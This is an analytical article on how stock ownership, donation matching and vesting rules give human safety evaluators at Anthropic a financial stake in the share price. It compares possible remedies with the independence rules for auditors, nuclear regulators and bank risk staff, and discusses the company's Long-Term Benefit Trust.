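One proposal is to help employees give their stock away, and Anthropic has done this on a large scale. About half of its staff take part in its donation programme, according to Canelakes. The company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer employees pledge. The Anthropic employee who replied to Scholl said early staff could have up to half of their equity matched. The limit for new staff is 25% of their grant, according to Anthropic's recruitment page *Shape how AI meets the world*.

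Donors still have a financial reason to care about the share price, because it determines how much they give. The next table shows what a 5% fall costs an employee with $10 million in stock who pledges as much as Anthropic will match.

| Employee | Personal loss | Loss to charity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Newer employee, 25% pledged | $375,000 | $250,000 | $625,000 |
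| Early employee, 50% pledged | $250,000 | $1 million | $1.25 million |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal loss. But if they care as much about the charities as about their own money, the match makes the fall two and a half times as painful. Wanting money for malaria nets or AI safety research also doesn't feel like greed, so they may find it easier to justify a risky launch to themselves.

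Not everyone will react this way. A donor whose main aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe has little reason to risk one for the sake of donations. The Anthropic employee argued that their own stock added very little to the donation motive, because colleagues with similar aims would give away vastly more than the employee could.

That argument also shows that paying staff in cash would do little to solve the problem. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at $95 each. A 5% fall in the share price would cost charities about $3.8 billion. An evaluator who owned no stock but supported the same charities would still have reason to regret that loss.

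Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that shareholders bear the cost. Paying 100 evaluators in cash would cost $150 million a year. By TechCrunch's estimate, the matching shares alone are worth more than 350 times that, so Anthropic could afford both.

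Pledges also vary in how binding they are. The Anthropic employee described their own pledge as legally binding. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, but the prospectus calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Because the founders can still change their minds, the pledges hardly reduce their personal stake.

Donating shares would reduce the conflict of interest more if the charity received them early and sold them immediately, because the donor would then have no reason to watch their price. However, Anthropic's lock-up delays most such gifts until spring 2027, and a charity or donor's fund may choose to keep the shares it receives.

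### Support for people who resign

Cash pay and forced sales mainly address staff's financial stake in the share price. To make it easier to resign over safety, a company could let stock keep vesting after an employee leaves. If the researcher in the example left after a year and vesting continued for 12 months, they would keep $3 million of the $9 million they would otherwise lose. The 2024 "right to warn" principles would not have required this, because they protected only vested stock.

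Many companies continue or speed up vesting for employees who retire, become disabled or die, and some large American banks have done so for employees who leave for government jobs. No frontier AI company is known to do the same for employees who resign over a safety dispute.

The difficulty is deciding who qualifies. People who were leaving anyway would have an incentive to claim a safety objection to get the $3 million. The company could require a written warning before the resignation and ask an independent panel to check that it was made in good faith, without having to decide whether it was right. Requiring a warning would also encourage people to put their concerns in writing while managers could still act on them.

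For former employees who want to speak publicly, the drawback of continued vesting is that they keep a financial interest in the share price for another year. If the company can also stop the vesting over a critical article, they face much of the threat in OpenAI's old exit papers. The company would avoid both problems by fixing the amount in cash on the day the person resigns and paying it whatever they say afterwards.

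Donors outside the company could set up a fund for people who leave. A $100 million fund could replace all the lost stock of only 11 researchers, at $9 million each. The same money could pay 500 people a non-profit salary of $200,000 for a year. A fund would therefore do better to pay for living costs and lawyers, which people with little vested stock need most. Whistleblower awards can't replace such a fund, because much of what worries safety staff is lawful.

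Even a modest fund could damage its recipients' credibility. Jacob Coxon could say that he had given up his Anthropic stock and got nothing in return, but a critic with a grant from a campaign group would face questions about who was paying. A fund could reduce suspicion by supporting people whether or not they spoke publicly. It would also have to choose its donors carefully, since much of the money now becoming available for AI safety is Anthropic stock. There seems to be no established fund that replaces equity for people who leave AI companies over safety.

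### Equity that pays only if AI goes well

A more ambitious idea is to give staff a kind of equity that pays out only if advanced AI turns out to be safe and greatly benefits the world. If an evaluator stood to receive $10 million from it in 2040, a decision that raised the chance of a disaster by one percentage point would reduce their expected payout by $100,000, even if the decision doubled the company's profits.

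Ordinary stock would also be worthless if AI killed everyone. The new equity would differ from it mainly after a smaller disaster that did great harm but left the company profitable.

Someone would also have to define success and judge it many years later, when the company might no longer exist. If staff were paid only when their own company's AI succeeded, they would still want to beat their rivals. A payment that depended on how AI turned out for the world, whoever built it, would avoid that, but each employee would have so little influence over the result that the payment might barely affect their decisions. No AI company appears to have issued anything like it.

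### Auditors, nuclear regulators and bank risk staff

Many other industries limit what people who check safety or honesty may own. The strictest rules usually apply to outsiders. Under US securities rules, an accounting firm isn't independent if anyone on the audit team owns even one share of the company it audits. The ban also covers their immediate families and the people who supervise the audit. The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years, so the rules address personal loyalty as well as money.

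The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars many of its employees, their spouses and their young children from owning stock in companies on a list it keeps, such as owners of nuclear plants. Federal officials also may not work on matters that affect their own finances. US tax law lets officials who must sell assets to comply with ethics rules postpone tax on the gain if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds. An early Anthropic employee with a large untaxed gain could not postpone the tax this way if the company ordered a sale.

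Most AI evaluators are employees, though, and the rules for employees are looser. Quality-assurance staff at American nuclear plants must be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures when those conflict with safety, but they may own their employer's stock. Internal auditors at listed companies can generally own their employer's stock too.

European banking law is perhaps the closest parallel. It requires banks to pay risk and compliance staff according to how well they do their own jobs, independently of the results of the businesses they oversee. A bank also can't remove its head of risk without the board's approval. But the law generally requires banks to pay part of senior staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments rather than cash, because legislators wanted bankers to lose money if their risks went wrong later.

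These examples support Scholl's principle more than the specific remedy he proposes. Elsewhere, employees who check risk can own company stock because outsiders who own none also check the company. AI companies still base most release decisions on tests by their own staff, so it is reasonable to ask more of those employees than a bank asks of its risk team. The bank rule on dismissal would be worth copying either way, because it protects employees' jobs and paying them in cash does not.

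More outside checking would reduce the need for strict rules on employees' stock. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it without waiting for its rivals to do the same. These evaluators could be barred from owning shares in the company, as auditors are, but they would still depend on employees who own stock to show them where to look.

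### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic already applies Scholl's principle at the top of the company through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove a majority of the board. When the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, Anthropic explained that trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* originally described five financially disinterested trustees, while the announcement about Bernanke names four.

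The trustees' independence is valuable, but they are not closely involved in decisions about particular models. They choose directors and give advice, while managers and the board run the company. At least some directors probably own stock, because Anthropic included them among those who could sell on the first day of trading. The founders and employees, who together can overrule the trustees, own a lot of stock.

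The trustees own no stock, but on technical questions, such as whether a model is dangerous, they will have to rely largely on evaluators who do. Anthropic told investors that the trust was meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but the company describes the four trustees' experience as being in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good body for governing a company but not an AI safety body.
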